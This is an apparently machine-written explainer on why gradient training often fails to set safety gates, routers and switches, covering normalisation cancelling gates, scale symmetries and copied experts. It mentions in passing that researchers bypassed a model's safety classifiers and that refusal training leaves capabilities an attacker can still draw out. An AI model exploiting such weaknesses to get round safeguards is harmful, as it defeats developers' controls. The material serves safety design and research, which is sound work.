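# Why standard training often fails to teach built-in safety switches and routing controls

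## What is a built-in safety switch, and how would training set it?

A built-in safety switch is a component inside a neural network whose setting turns a behaviour or capability on or off. A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in a series of layers, and outputs numbers. The multipliers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs suit the developer. A language model's input is text, split into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for each token that could come next.

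Developers want switches because some knowledge can be used for both good and harm. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing how to make vaccines overlaps with knowing how to make biological weapons. If a developer could turn off the component that holds this knowledge for the public and leave it on for a vetted laboratory, they wouldn't have to choose between withholding the model and releasing all of it.

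Adding such a component takes a few lines of code, but getting training to use it is hard because the usual training objectives score the model's outputs and contain no term for the component.

### A gate, a router and a circuit breaker

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal inside the network, so the signal passes unchanged at 1 and stops at 0. *SATFormer* (2026) describes a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a path that carries information from the first layer directly to later ones. A learned gate controls that path separately for each token and each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. A gate of exactly zero closes the path for that head at that token.

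A router is a small learned component that selects which parts of a network process an input. Routers usually belong to mixture-of-experts models, which replace one large block with many parallel sub-networks called experts. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the standard router in current open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) is a single linear map from a token's internal vector to one score per expert. Only the highest-scoring experts then process that token.

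Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a large example. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes its routing step. The router multiplies a vector of 7,168 numbers by a learned matrix to get 896 scores, one for each expert. It squashes each score into the range between 0 and 1, adds a correction specific to each expert, and keeps the top 16. The model then adds up the outputs of those 16 experts, weighting each by its squashed score, rescaled and without the correction.

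SATFormer's gate is meant to help prediction and K3's router to save computation, and neither was built for safety. Much of what researchers know about training gates and routers comes from such work, so applying it to safety switches is an inference.

A circuit breaker interrupts a model while it is producing something harmful. For the best-known version, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing models so that internal activity on harmful text turns away from its direction in the original model, while activity on harmless text stays close to what it was. They computed both training losses on this internal activity, not on the output text. The result is a switch only in a loose sense, because no separate part of the model does the interrupting.

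Other designs do include a switch. Roland and colleagues give a model removable modules that the developer turns on or off for each deployment. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) puts a single readable bit in the middle of the network to select between helping and refusing.

### Safeguards outside the network

The safeguards that companies rely on today are often different. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current version, the arrangement is still in place, with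 flagged cybersecurity queries normally going to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to the newer Opus 5.

Training a classifier is comparatively simple. Its only output is a verdict, which training can score directly against labelled examples, and a developer who dislikes the verdicts can change the examples. Anthropic twice corrected Fable 5's safeguards by changing the classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August change that made the safeguards less restrictive. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, built new training data from them and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%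 in its own tests.

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) distinguishes a gate, which removes a capability, from a filter, which withholds the capability's output but leaves the capability intact. Fable 5's safeguards also leave the capability in place. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of cyber defenders, is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Roland and colleagues group refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, with filters because it restricts only the output, so an attacker may still draw the capability out.

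Anyone who can retrain the weights could undo the gating, so Vanagas and colleagues assume that users can only send queries.

### How training changes a parameter

Training tries to lower the loss, a single number that is lower when the model's output is better. For next-token prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

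The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter a short distance against its slope, so the loss doesn't move a parameter whose slope is zero, even if its designer thinks it is important.

Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass, from the loss towards the input. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule in recursive form. The slope at any point in the network is a sum over the points it feeds into, and each term is the slope at that later point times the local rate of change between the two. Because the rule multiplies along each path, a zero anywhere on a path blocks the signal along that path to every earlier point. For example, a SATFormer gate closed to zero blocks both the information coming directly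 from the first layer and the direct gradient back to it.

A transformer passes information between layers through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Layers normally rescale a vector to a fixed size before using it, a step called normalisation. The common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) become identical, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. K3 has one such step right after the weighted sum of its 16 expert outputs.

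Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Language models use it to produce their final probabilities, and many routers use it to weight experts. The models in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) apply softmax to 16 scores, keep the two largest weights and rescale those two weights to add up to 1.

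### A toy network with one gate

A network with a single gate is enough to show what training does to a switch. Let x be the vector in the residual stream and b the output of a branch that a developer could remove. The gate g scales the branch:

u = x + g·b, where g = sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The parameter a can take any value, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 (branch off) and 1 (branch fully on). A layer in Roland and colleagues' modular model has almost the same form, with a main block plus extra modules that are each multiplied by 0 or 1. But the data's label determines those multipliers during training and the developer chooses them afterwards, so they are not learned.

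Write d for the gradient of the loss L at u. If a rises by a small amount ε, the gate rises by g(1−g)·ε, since g(1−g) is the slope of the sigmoid. The vector u then moves by g(1−g)·ε·b, and the loss changes by the dot product of d with that movement. Dividing by ε gives the gradient of the gate's parameter:

dL/da = g(1−g)·(d·b)

Training closes the gate when d·b is positive, which means that more of the branch would increase the loss, and opens it when d·b is negative. The factor g(1−g) measures how responsive the gate is. It equals 0.25 when the gate is half open and 0.0099 when the gate is at 0.01.

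Suppose u holds two scores, one for refusing a request and one for complying, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Let x = (1, 0), which favours refusal, and b = (0, 2), which favours compliance. If a starts at 0, then g = 0.5 and u = (1, 1), so each response has probability 0.5. The correct response in the training example is refusal, so the loss is 0.693.

For softmax with this loss, d is the probabilities minus the target, which gives (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). So d·b = 1, and dL/da = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. With a step size of 1, a drops to −0.25 and the gate drops to about 0.438, which is the direction a safety designer would want. The probability of refusing rises to 0.531 and the loss falls to 0.633.

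A real model usually computes *a* from the input, for example as *a* = *w*·*h*, where *h* is the token's internal vector and *w* is a learned vector. This lets the gate close for a request about pathogens and stay open for one about cooking. The gradient for *w* is the gradient for *a* times *h*.

### What standard objectives leave open

The step above changed only the gate. Ordinary training changes everything at once, and x also has a gradient, which is the whole of d. If x could be adjusted directly, a step of size 1 on x alone would give x = (1.5, −0.5), a refusal probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. This is about six times the improvement from the gate step, and it leaves the switch unchanged. The ratio depends on the numbers used here (a larger b would favour the gate), but changing x can lower the loss whatever the numbers are.

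The loss does not favour one way over the other. It is the same with x = (1, 1) and the gate shut as with x = (1, 0) and the gate half open, because u is the same in both cases. No standard objective measures where in the network a behaviour arose. Next-token prediction scores the probability of the next token, supervised fine-tuning does the same on example answers that the developer selected, and reward-based training scores the model's responses. Cloud and colleagues start from the observation that developers train networks mainly on inputs and outputs, "without regard for their internal mechanisms".

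Output-only training can still shape a gate. In SATFormer, many gates in the early layers ended up at or near zero, with stronger access deeper in the network, although nobody had specified that pattern. A gate gets a training signal when it helps with prediction, so a safety switch gets one only if the training data make the switch useful for prediction.

Developers who want to influence a network's internals directly can add an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that is often computed from something inside the network. This is routine for routers. *EMO* (2026), for instance, combines next-token prediction with a term that encourages even use of the experts. That term is meant to improve efficiency and does not specify what each expert should hold.

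### Four conditions

For training to teach a network to use a safety switch, four things have to hold:

1. The loss depends on the setting of the switch.
2. A usable gradient reaches the switch.
3. That gradient points towards the setting the designer wants.
4. The rest of the network relies on the switch, with no way around it.

This list is a way to organize the question. It is not a published theorem, and nobody has proved that it is complete.

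In the toy network, the loss stops depending on the gate if the branch outputs nothing or if a later step cancels the gate's effect, and no amount of training can then set the gate.

A gate can also receive no gradient even when it matters to the loss. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) reports an example with gates that had no safety purpose. On a copying task, the usual starting bias put the input of every gate below zero. Gates whose functions are flat below zero therefore output exactly zero, with zero gradient in every parameter, and accuracy stayed at chance. Changing only the starting bias, to 0, closed the accuracy gap with sigmoid gates, which did not need the change because a sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero.

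In practice, "usable" is the weaker point. *When Adaptation Fails* (2026) studied gates meant to adapt the prompts of vision-language models. The gates' gradients were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the prompts' gradients, and the gates barely changed. All the gating strategies also performed almost identically, so the loss may hardly have depended on the gates in the first place, which is a different failure but looks much the same from outside.

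The training data determine whether a training step opens or closes the gate. If we relabel the worked example so that it calls for compliance, d becomes (0.5, −0.5), d·b becomes −1, and the same training step opens the gate to 0.562 instead of closing it, with a gradient as strong as before.

The last condition is the easiest to miss, because a gate can reach the right setting and still control very little. The rest of the network may have learned to produce the behaviour on its own, bypassing the gate. The nearest evidence comes from safety training without switches. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from earlier work that training on demonstrations or preferences mostly suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. Zou and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of internal activity: refusal training induces refusal states, but an attacker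 who gets past those can still reach the harmful states. Since these models had no switch, the findings cannot show that a switch would fail. They do establish that a model can give the right outputs in training while the capability remains intact, and a loss computed only from outputs would count that model as a success.

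## When does normalisation hide a switch from the loss?

A gate can fail regardless of the training data, and even without a bypass, because a later step in the network can cancel it. That step is usually normalisation, since a gate changes only the size of the vector it multiplies and normalisation removes differences in size.

### A gate directly before a normalisation

Let a gate g multiply a vector v, and let the result go straight into RMSNorm. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, so g cancels:

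RMSNorm(g·v) = g·v / (g·RMS(v)) = v / RMS(v)

If the rest of the network receives g·v only through RMSNorm's division, the loss is the same for every positive g, so dL/dg = 0 for all such g. RMSNorm's learned weights don't change this because they are applied after the division.

If v = (3, 4), its root mean square is √12.5, or about 3.536, so the output with the gate fully open (g = 1) is (0.849, 1.131). At g = 0.01, the vector shrinks to (0.03, 0.04) and its root mean square to 0.03536, so the output is still (0.849, 1.131). The branch is therefore fully on, although a designer who reads 0.01 on the gate would think it is 99% off.

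The same result follows from the gradient. Let u be the vector that enters the normalisation. Rescaling u doesn't change the loss, so L(c·u) = L(u) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives u·∇L(u) = 0, so the gradient at u is perpendicular to u. The gate can only rescale u, so its own gradient is zero. This holds for each training example, so more data or larger batches can't help.

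### What happens at exactly zero

At g = 0 the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant ε to the mean square before taking the root, so the output at g = 0 is zero and the branch is off.

The constant also makes the output depend slightly on g everywhere. The calculation below uses v = (3, 4) and ε = 0.000001.

| Gate g | Output size, as a share of full size | Slope of that share with respect to g |
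|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00% | 0.00000008 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 71 |
| 0.0001 | 33.3% | about 3,000 |
| 0 | 0% | about 3,500 |

Nearly all of the switching happens below 0.001. A developer who tests the gate by hand at 0 and at 1 would find that it works perfectly, yet training that starts anywhere in the normal range gets almost no slope to follow. Close to zero the slope is so steep that one ordinary step could jump across the whole transition. (A sigmoid gate at 0.0001 also has the separate problem of saturation.)

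*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this constant in a trained language model with added scale-correcting modules. Multiplying the vectors that enter the first layer by 0.1 raised the loss only from 3.204 to 3.205, but multiplying them by 0.01 raised it by 1.406. The paper attributes the larger increase to the fixed constants in the denominators and to scale estimates that the model had stored during training.

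### Which gates this affects

The result requires a single number that multiplies a whole vector, a normalisation downstream, and no path that bypasses the normalisation. The normalisation doesn't have to be the next operation, because a matrix without a bias term passes the factor g through unchanged, and so does ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. Adding a bias breaks the cancellation, and so does a sigmoid, because its output is not proportional to its input.

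Kimi K3, for instance, normalises the sum of its expert outputs. A gate that scaled this sum before the normalisation, to turn all the experts down together, would have no effect at any positive value, although a gate on a single expert's output still would.

Kim and colleagues tested the cancellation in trained models. For each type of weight matrix, they measured how fast the loss changes when every entry grows by the same factor. A gate on the matrix's output would receive the same gradient at g = 1, although none of these models had such a gate. One of the models normalises the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to select which tokens to read. For the matrices that produce them, the largest gradient in any layer was about 0.00000001, which is rounding error. For the other matrices in the same model, the largest gradients were between 0.0046 and 0.021. The theory correctly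 predicted which gradients would vanish in all 54 cases across eight models with 124 million parameters, and in all 34 cases at 1 billion parameters.

In the same measurements, no type of matrix had a vanishing gradient in the common Pre-LN design, which normalises the input to each block but leaves the residual stream unnormalised. The values ranged from 0.0035 to 0.026. So normalisation doesn't automatically hide a transformer's gates from the loss; it depends on exactly where the normalisation is applied.

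### A gate on one branch of a sum

The toy network's gate, u = x + g·b, still affects the output when a normalisation follows it. With x = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the normalised output is (1.414, 0) when the gate is closed, (1, 1) when it is half open and (0.632, 1.265) when it is fully open. Changing g changes the direction of the sum, which normalisation preserves. The exception is a branch that points exactly along the sum, because changing g then changes only the sum's length, which normalisation removes.

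But the gradient can be weak. If e is the gradient just after the normalisation, and b⊥ is the part of b perpendicular to u, then

dL/dg = (e·b⊥) / RMS(u)

If e and b⊥ stay the same, making the residual stream 100 times larger makes the gate gradient 100 times smaller. *GPAS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in deep Pre-LN models the variance of the stream often grows exponentially with depth, until the stream dominates what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to it. This growth would shrink the gradient to a safety gate on a late block.

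Some transformers also normalise each block's output f before adding it to the stream x. This hides the gate g from the loss if g is applied before the normalisation, as in x + RMSNorm(g·f), but not if it is applied afterwards, as in x + g·RMSNorm(f).

### A gate on the whole residual stream

Chen and colleagues propose giving each layer a learned gate on the whole stream to counter the growth in variance. The forward pass multiplies the stream by β = 1 − SiLU(α), where α is the learned parameter and SiLU(α) = α·sigmoid(α). The backward pass skips this multiplication, so β does not reduce the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

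In a Pre-LN model the next block normalises its input first, so β has no effect on what that block computes. The gate takes effect when the block's output is added to the stream, which β has rescaled. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) before scaling and the next block adds (2, 0). With β = 1 the sum is (5, 4). With β = 0.5 it is (3.5, 2), which points closer to the direction of the block's output.

Kim and colleagues measured how much this balance matters by rescaling the stream halfway through trained models. In the Pre-LN model, multiplying the stream by 10 raised the loss from 3.118 to 5.239, and multiplying it by 0.1 raised the loss to 10.581. Two other designs, including nGPT, normalise the stream after every addition and so leave no path around the normalisation. Rescaling the stream left their loss unchanged to three decimal places.

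Both results suggest that a gate in this position would work poorly as a safety switch. In nGPT the gate has no effect. In the Pre-LN model it upsets the balance between all earlier and all later layers, which damages the model generally rather than removing one capability.

### Gates that share their scale with weights

A gate's value can be meaningless even when the gate affects the loss. Suppose a branch computes g·W·h, where g is the gate, W is a weight matrix and h is its input. Doubling g and halving W leaves the output unchanged, so the loss can only determine the product g·W.

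Training then splits the product in a way that depends on where it started. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, and write ⟨G, W⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The chain rule gives

dL/dg = ⟨G, W⟩ and ∇L(W) = g·G

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each parameter moves at a speed equal to minus its gradient. Under gradient flow,

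d(g²)/dt = −2g·⟨G, W⟩ and d(‖W‖²)/dt = −2⟨W, g·G⟩ = −2g·⟨G, W⟩

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The two rates are equal, so g² − ‖W‖² never changes. For a sigmoid gate with parameter a, the same calculation shows that 2(a + eᵃ) − ‖W‖² stays constant.

An example with a single weight shows why this matters to a safety designer. Suppose training turns the branch off by driving g·W from 2 to 0. If it starts at g = 1 and W = 2, g² − W² stays at −3, so it must end at g = 0 and W = 1.73, with the gate closed and the branch intact. If it starts at g = 2 and W = 1, g² − W² stays at +3, so it must end at g = 1.73 and W = 0, with the gate wide open and the branch erased. Both runs begin and end with the same outputs, but after the second, the branch could not be turned back on for a vetted laboratory.

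Rescaling is less of a problem for a gate computed from the input. If the gate is 0.1 for pathogen requests and 0.9 for cooking requests, rescaling W changes the branch's strength on both but preserves the ninefold ratio between them, so the ratio is meaningful even where the individual values aren't.

Actual training departs from gradient flow. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the conservation law to a broad family of such symmetries, then adds weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters, and the noise from training on random batches. Weight decay pulls the conserved quantity, g² − ‖W‖², towards zero, so an unrestricted gate drifts towards the same size as ‖W‖. If the task needs a product of size 25, the gate moves towards 5, and if it needs 100, the gate moves towards 10. Gradient noise on the gate pushes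 the conserved quantity up and gradient noise on the weights pushes it down, until the forces balance. The gate's final value then depends on the decay rate, the learning rate and the batch size as well as the task.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also matters. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) compares how far different optimisers' steps depart from the constraints that such symmetries place on gradients. The steps departed much further with Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, and with optimisers that are themselves neural networks than with Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The conservation law therefore can't be used to predict where a gate will end up under every optimiser.

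### How scale-invariant are real networks?

When a weight matrix's output goes straight into a normalisation, the loss has zero slope along the matrix's own length, just as it does for a hidden gate. The matrix can still learn by changing direction, but this makes it longer. For example, a step of length 1 at right angles to (3, 4), which has length 5, gives a vector of length √26, about 5.10. Ziyin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional loss, where gradient flow keeps the norm constant but SGD has to move outward.

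Assuming exact scale invariance, *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) calculates that the weight norm eventually grows with the fourth root of the number of steps under SGD, and with the square root under Muon, an optimiser that discards the overall size of the gradient. The gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the norm. *Symmetry-Invariant Optimization in Deep Networks* (Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla, 2015) had already described this shrinkage as a problem for training.

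A gate is a single number with no direction to change, so a gate hidden by normalisation receives no gradient from the loss. It may still move during training for other reasons, so movement alone doesn't show that it is learning. Weight decay on a sigmoid gate's parameter pulls the parameter towards 0 and the gate towards half open, whatever the data. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so it could amplify rounding errors into visible steps.

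Li also checked the invariance assumption on a small language model. If it holds, the cosine between each weight matrix and its gradient should be 0. The average over 24 matrices was +0.0000 at one checkpoint from one training run and −0.0003 at one checkpoint from another. Li calls this a single sanity check and warns that real networks are only approximately invariant, since biases, residual connections and an unnormalised last layer all break the invariance.

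The check is weaker than the tiny numbers make it look. One type of matrix in that model has 384 × 1,536 entries, and two unrelated random matrices of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative. The measurements by Kim and colleagues are more informative because they compare matrices whose gradient should vanish with matrices whose gradient shouldn't.

Developers of large models rely on this approximation. When Reflection AI tuned the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, it treated the loss as roughly unaffected by the scale of matrices that feed a normalisation. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that validation loss was generally flat across a wide range of settings for the weight norm. By the report's formula, the norm settles at a value proportional to the peak learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the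 weight decay. A gate that shares its scale with such weights could therefore give different readings in two equally good runs with different learning rates.

### Learned gates that stop moving

The gates Chen and colleagues studied had a usable gradient, and training moved them. They started at α = 0, and in 1-billion-parameter models they changed most during the first 10–20% of training, then stayed fairly stable. Chen and colleagues suggest one likely reason is bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits and may suppress small updates.

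This is plausible because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so an update below 0.001 rounds back to the old value. The learning rate for these models was 0.0005, roughly the size of a typical Adam step, so a parameter stored in bfloat16 could climb from 0 to 0.25 and then get stuck. Many training set-ups avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of every parameter.

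Chen and colleagues did not test the explanation, and others are possible. The gates may have reached good values. The learning rate also finished its initial rise at exactly 10% of training, and in one model a gradient spike disturbed the gates at about that point.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took the final gate values from a trained model and fixed them from the start of a new run. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 22.46, worse than with learned gates (20.35) or no gates at all (21.35). They conclude that gates need to adapt during training. The result also fits the view that a gate's value is meaningful only together with the weights that developed around it.

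### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to put the gate after the normalisation, as Kim and colleagues do in their transformer. Their model removes the part of each block's output that points along the stream, normalises the rest and multiplies it by a learned number α before adding it to the stream. Since the stream also has a fixed size, α equals the size of the addition relative to the stream. In an eight-layer model α starts at 0.25, so each addition is initially a quarter as large as the stream. Leaving out the normalisation of the block's output raised a small model's loss from 3.885 to 4.486. This loss measures prediction quality, and nobody has tested the design as a safety switch.

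The matrix has to come first, followed by the normalisation, the gate and the addition. A learned matrix between the normalisation and the addition, or the learned weights inside RMSNorm, would again let changes in the weights offset changes in the gate's scale. Even with the right order, later layers can learn to amplify the directions the branch writes to, so the gate's value fixes the size of the addition but not its eventual influence.

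Developers can also fix the norm of the weights, which rules out doubling g and halving W. Badrinarayanan and colleagues subtract the part of the gradient that points along the weight vector before each step, then rescale the vector to length 1 after it. The model nGPT also keeps its weights at unit norm. Fixing the norm gives the gate's value a stable meaning, but a gate directly before a normalisation stays hidden from the loss.

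Rounding is the easiest problem to fix. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.00000003 apart, so rounding barely changes a step of 0.0005. A model with one gate per layer has so few gates that storing them in this format takes negligible extra memory.

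## Why do symmetric parameters receive no gradient?

Normalisation undoes a gate's effect on the signal, so the loss does not depend on the gate. Even without normalisation, the loss does not depend on a switch between two branches if both compute the same thing.

Suppose a switch p, a number between 0 and 1, mixes the outputs of two branches, E1 and E2:

u = p·E1 + (1−p)·E2

If p rises by a small amount ε, u moves by ε·(E1 − E2). With d again standing for the gradient of the loss at u,

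dL/dp = d·(E1 − E2)

If the branches are copies, E1 − E2 is zero, so the switch's gradient is zero on every training example. The switch gets a large gradient only once the branches differ clearly. For instance, suppose both branches output (1, 1), where the entries are again the scores for refusing and complying. Then u is (1, 1) for every p. If the correct response is refusal and p is 0.5, changing E1 to (1.01, 0.99) gives the switch a gradient of about −0.01, and changing it to (2, 0) gives −0.54.

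Parameters are symmetric when swapping or reflecting them leaves the loss unchanged. Here, swapping the two branches and replacing p with 1−p gives the same u. Symmetric parameters with equal values can still receive a gradient that changes them equally, but not one that makes them differ.

### A safe path and an ordinary path

A designer could copy one block of an existing model, name one copy the safe path and the other the ordinary path, and train a switch to choose between them. Copying is attractive because the model works exactly as before when training starts. But since the two copies are identical, changing the switch doesn't change the model's output, so the switch starts with no gradient.

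The branches do have gradients. Each receives the gradient passed back through u, multiplied by p for the first branch and by 1−p for the second. At p = 0.5 the two gradients are equal, so the copies take identical steps and stay identical. At p = 0.7, plain SGD moves the first copy faster and the two separate. Adam rescales gradients in a way that removes this constant factor, so the copies stay almost identical.

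Computing the switch from the input helps. If p is 0.7 for pathogen requests and 0.4 for cooking requests, the copies learn from different mixtures of examples and diverge. But p has to differ between requests before training starts. If p = sigmoid(w·h) and w starts at zero, p is 0.5 for every request and the copies never diverge.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes a similar design, built to separate answering with extended reasoning from answering without it, not for safety. Its two experts start as exact copies of one block, so the model's output probabilities are at first the same in both modes. The experts diverge only because the examples for the two modes produce different gradients. Copying does no harm here because the mode label, not a learned switch, assigns each example to an expert.

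### Experts copied from a dense model

The same problem arises in sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying one block into several experts. Developers do this to avoid training the larger model from scratch.

Many routers give the selected experts weights that add up to 1. If two identical experts receive weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.7·E + 0.3·E = E. Any other split would give the same result, so the router receives no gradient. If the weights don't add up to 1, the router does receive a gradient, but only for the total weight, not for which copy should process the token.

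*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) uses a randomly initialised router to differentiate experts that start as identical copies. The router sends different tokens to different copies, so they learn different things. Adding random noise to each copy had little or no effect in small amounts and hurt performance in large amounts. With limited training, experts that started from random weights did worse than the copies because they lacked what the dense model had learned. They caught up only with more training.

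The random router does separate the copies, but slowly. Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, found that plain copying makes it hard for experts to specialise and slows long training runs. They instead redraw the weights of a random share of the internal units in each expert, matching the mean and spread of the old weights. One of the resulting models, with 5.9 billion active parameters, performed about as well as a 13-billion-parameter dense model with roughly a quarter of the training computation.

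Later recipes build on this. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* redraws each weight in the routed experts with probability 0.55 and keeps one shared expert as an exact copy. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose developers expanded 20 experts to 460, making 23 versions of each. They redrew half of each version's internal units, but the versions were still so alike that the router had almost no early signal for telling them apart. So the developers added randomness to the router's selections to keep the versions in use until they differed.

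Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SPRI*, compared several ways of breaking the tie. They upcycled a small speech model and trained it to translate English speech into 15 languages.

| Starting point of the experts | Difference between experts | Drift from the dense model | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.01% | 1.64 | 17.19 |
| Copies plus noise | 2% | 1.64 | 18.36 |
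| Partly redrawn copies | 99.99% | 4.93 | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 88.02% | 0.12 | 22.24 |

The dense model, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 19.66, so the first three methods made the model worse. SPRI keeps a full copy of the original block as a shared expert. It then splits one of the block's matrices into components, scales them down to a thousandth of the matrix's size, and gives different components to different groups of experts.

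Another of Shan and colleagues' experiments weakens the table's suggestion that more difference between experts is better. They changed only how the matrix in each routed expert started and kept the rest of SPRI. Exact copies scored 19.64, and partly redrawn copies scored 18.94. So the kind of difference matters, and random damage to a trained block is a poor kind. All these results measure model quality, not whether a router placed a particular capability in a particular expert, as a safety switch would require.

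The tie can also be broken in the optimiser. In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) doubled the width of a model partway through training by copying existing units. The copies received identical gradients and stayed identical under both AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Muon, which the paper calls a "symmetry lock". Both optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. Yu and colleagues found that the copies stayed identical when these averages were copied to the new units or reset for all units, but diverged when the averages were reset only for the new units. They also temporarily raised the learning rate for the new units alone.

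When they widened the experts this way, plain copying ended with a loss of 2.3276 and the full method with 2.3153. A model trained at the larger size from the start reached 2.3096. The full method therefore closed about two thirds of the gap, without changing the model's outputs at the moment of copying.

### The mirror-symmetry theorem

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves a general result that covers all these cases. A loss has a mirror symmetry if reflecting the parameters in some flat surface, the mirror, leaves the loss on every training example unchanged. For two interchangeable parameters, the reflection swaps their values, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the mirror is the line where they are equal. For the switch p = sigmoid(w·h), the mirror contains every point where the two branches have equal weights and w is zero.

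According to the theorem, the gradient at a point on the mirror never points off it. This is because the loss at a distance s off the mirror in one direction is the same as at distance s in the opposite direction, and a smooth function with equal values at s and −s has zero slope at s = 0. This holds for every example separately, so training that starts exactly on the mirror stays there, regardless of the data or how the examples are batched.

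Weight decay can also make the mirror attractive. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. Moving from (1, 3) to the nearest point on the mirror, (2, 2), lowers that sum from 10 to 8. The rest of the loss may rise, but with enough weight decay the total still falls. Ziyin also proves, under a smoothness assumption, that strong enough decay places every minimum of the loss on the mirror. For two copied branches, this would mean that the loss is lowest when they are identical, even if making them different would somewhat improve performance on the task.

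Ziyin looked for this effect in an image classifier, ResNet18. With weight decay, the units in its second-to-last layer formed groups that responded to images in nearly the same way. Such groups were rare without weight decay.

Gradient noise can also pull parameters towards the mirror. Close to the mirror, each step multiplies their distance from it, s, by 1 − λh, where λ is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the current example's loss in the direction that leaves the mirror. Suppose h is 1.6 for half of the examples and −2 for the other half, and λ is 0.5. The average curvature is −0.2, so training on all the data at once multiplies s by 1.1 at each step, and the parameters move away from the mirror. Training on one example at a time multiplies s by either 0.2 or 2. One step of each kind multiplies s by 0.4, so over many steps s shrinks towards zero.

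With λ = 0.05, the two factors are 0.92 and 1.1. Their product is 1.012, which is above 1, so training escapes. The effect therefore needs a large learning rate, small batches or noisy data. Ziyin's derivation also assumes that the other parameters change slowly.

### An example with two numbers

Take the loss

L = (1 − uv)² + c(u² + v²)

where u and v are now single numbers and c sets the strength of weight decay. We can treat u as a gate and v as the strength of its branch, in a task that needs their product to be 1. Swapping u and v doesn't change the loss, so if they start equal they stay equal. Under gradient flow, both then follow

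du/dt = 2u(1 − u² − c)

At u = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so the branch stays off even though turning it on would lower the loss. If u starts slightly above zero, it grows slowly. Without decay, u takes about 3.2 units of time to get from 0.001 to 0.5, and about 6.6 units from 0.000001. Starting a thousand times closer to zero only about doubles the time, so a tiny nonzero starting value delays training but doesn't stop it.

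With decay at c = 0.5, u takes 6.6 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, compared with 3.2 without decay. It then settles at 0.707, where the product uv is half the value needed for the task. If c is 1 or more, u and v both fall to zero from any starting point.

The threshold is lower for a branch that is rarely useful. If only a share m of the training examples gives any reason to use the branch, the first term of the average loss becomes m(1 − uv)², and both numbers fall to zero once c reaches m. A branch that helps with one example in a thousand would disappear at c = 0.001. (This calculation is for plain gradient steps. AdamW rescales the gradient but not the decay, which changes the threshold.)

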